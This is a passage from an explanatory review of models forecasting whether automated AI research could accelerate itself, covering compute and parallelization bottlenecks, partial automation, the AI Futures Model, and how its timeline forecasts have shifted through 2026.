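The same bottleneck weakens the feedback loop afterwards. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two thirds of the weight in research effort. If better software only adds AI labour, it raises research effort only through the remaining third, which cuts the effective return to about a third of r, below 1. With these weights, r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate.

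Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab with a fixed number of chips can run more of them. This argument holds if researchers can learn what they need from experiments at a fixed level of capability. It fails if they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the next release, because the lab will use the efficiency gains to make that release more capable instead of training it with less compute. Whitfill and Wu's data on past substitution between compute and labour fit both possibilities.

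The time needed to train each model limits how fast AI-driven research gains can compound. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a threshold similar to Cunningham and colleagues' and adds the delay before an improvement is built into the next model and that model contributes to research. If each generation takes six months and returns 1.5 times the previous gain, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, no matter how fast the research goes. Forethought expects labs to shorten training runs as algorithms improve, although a lab that does so gives up some of the capability a longer run would have produced.

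Burtsev also shows why looking at one lab can be misleading. Suppose each 1 percent gain at either of two labs leads to a further gain of 0.7 percent at that lab and, through published work and staff who change jobs, 0.4 percent at the other. Neither lab could sustain an acceleration alone, but the two together could, because each 1 percent gain leads to further gains totaling 1.1 percent.

In practice the number of chips will also grow, partly because better models earn more money to buy them. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in an extended version of their condition. It could accelerate progress even if software alone would not, but they expect it to work more slowly, since companies have to raise the money and build the data centres. Power shortages and local opposition could slow it further. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months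 of 2026 after local opposition.

### Dividing work among many researchers

Even with unlimited chips, a lab may be unable to use millions of AI researchers at once, although the growth equation implies that it can. At λ = 0.5, a million times the research effort makes progress a thousand times as fast, so a field's efficiency would double in under six hours instead of every eight months.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. His example is a robot factory that hires every available engineer to improve its production line. Its productivity still won't double in ten minutes, because the engineers need several rounds of trying changes and seeing what happens. AI research also involves experiments that depend on the results of earlier ones.

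Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at one time. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of agents, raise the ceiling. What happens after automation depends on how quickly it rises:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of AI research, the usual condition for an explosion is unchanged.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, later.
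- If it only keeps pace with ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time rise in the ceiling for this reason. But identical copies also share blind spots, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

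Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see at what group size extra agents stop helping and whether better coordination tools change that size.

The closest existing evidence is about spending on a single run. METR had an agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, and compared its costs with those of human contributors, whose labour cost roughly $2,500 per 1 percent speed-up. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that agents quickly use up the easy ideas. This was one run on one problem, and a newer model might get further before stalling.

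### When AI can do only some of the tasks

Forethought's argument assumes full automation, but AI may speed up research for years before then. Tadepalli models this period, defining capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much of that work AI can do on a given chip.

If AI could do half of all research tasks in unlimited amounts, people would concentrate on the other half. Research effort could then rise at most twofold if every task were needed in fixed proportion, or at most 5.9-fold with the moderate substitution between tasks that Tadepalli assumes. Automating more tasks raises this limit but adds no AI labour, because the same chips are spread across more tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both AI capability and efficiency to improve quickly enough.

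Tadepalli measures capability by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of the tasks in its test suite. He estimates from his fit that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. He then removes the part of the horizon's growth that came from bigger training runs. This gives a return of 3.45, far above the required 1. For efficiency, he divides the logarithm of yearly growth in what a chip can deliver (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly staff growth (about 2.4-fold) and gets 1.07.

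Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. He also leaves out experimental compute. If we count research effort as tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues do for staff and chips together, the return on efficiency falls to 0.84 and the condition fails.

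The time horizon may also overstate the range of research tasks AI can do. METR's tasks have clear measures of success, and AI seems to be best at such tasks. In the system cards that Cunningham and colleagues review, models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimization problems, but often fail at complex debugging.

This could produce an acceleration limited to easily checked work. AI would improve the algorithms it can test automatically, and those algorithms would make it better at the same kind of testing, while its ability to do most other jobs improved at the old pace. Or it could produce a short spurt that ends when the parts of training that AI can't improve start to limit the rest. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a narrow system might discover something of wider use, such as a way for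 models to learn from far fewer examples.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tries to account for many of these bottlenecks in one forecast with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027.

The model treats research effort as the number of experiments a lab runs multiplied by how much it learns from each one. The number of experiments depends on coding labour and experimental compute. How much the lab learns from each experiment depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. As in the idea production function, further gains take more and more effort. Better methods and more training compute raise effective compute, which improves the coding ability and research taste of the next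 AI systems.

A simulation passes through three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a lab's coding. The model's creators extrapolate METR's time horizon to a level they think corresponds to an "automated coder", which a company would value more than its whole human coding staff. In the second stage, AI's research taste catches up with that of the best humans, at which point the lab no longer needs human researchers. The third stage lasts from then until superintelligence.

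By the third stage, experimental compute limits how much further coding can help, so the outcome depends mostly on taste. If only taste improves, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20 percent longer than the one before at the median settings, and progress fizzles out unless the lab gets more chips. Doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations, and in 17 percent of simulations each takes at most 0.7 times as long as the last. At a ratio of 0.7, ten doublings take 3.2 times as long as the first one alone, compared with 26 times at the median settings.

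Little data exists on taste, so the project estimates its rate of improvement from how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on other measures. Anthropic made a more direct comparison by testing Claude's research decisions against those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

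### Forecasts and how they have fared

The new model predicted that a superhuman coder would arrive almost five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had predicted. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help with research before coding was fully automated. The old model had a bug in how it estimated this help and also ignored diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the idea production function, a one-time doubling speeds up growth only temporarily.

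The forecasts have since moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cited faster growth in time horizons and the strength of Claude Opus 4.6 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. By August they had added other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, since nobody knows what time horizon it requires. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and that 0.5 gain doubles every six months, they will be five times as fast in 18 months.

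| Forecast made | By | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* model | Superhuman coder | January 2027 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI that replaces all human researchers | Around the end of 2028 |
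| November 2026 | All the project's forecasters | AI that replaces all human researchers | 2027 |

The dates for the two models use median settings, and the first assumes that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of a new estimate from METR. METR estimates that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. They published quickly and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors.

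METR's estimate is hard to reconcile with the uplift surveys. At λ = 0.5, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires 2.9 times the research effort. If AI only made staff more productive, and staff account for 30 percent of effort, it would have to make them 34 times as productive, or six times as productive at λ = 1. Models have improved since the spring surveys, and AI may also help labs choose better experiments and waste less compute. If these factors don't explain the gap, the estimate of the speed-up is probably too high.

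It also doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison covers 16 ECI points, so multiplying research effort by 2.9 over that range averages about 7 percent per point, less than half of their threshold. Anthropic's best models have gained more points since then, which lowers the average further, although the latest points may have raised research effort more than the earlier ones did. Burtsev notes more generally that fast progress can happen without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone notices faster progress.

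The project's record gives some reason for caution about its dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later revised to roughly 75 percent. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They graded their own work, and the result depends on the averaging method. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, raises the original estimate to about 75 percent.

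A 1.7-fold speed-up from AI would put that part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. New releases should make the estimate easier to check. If the frontier as a whole moved at twice its recent pace, the best ECI score would rise by about 28 points a year instead of 14.
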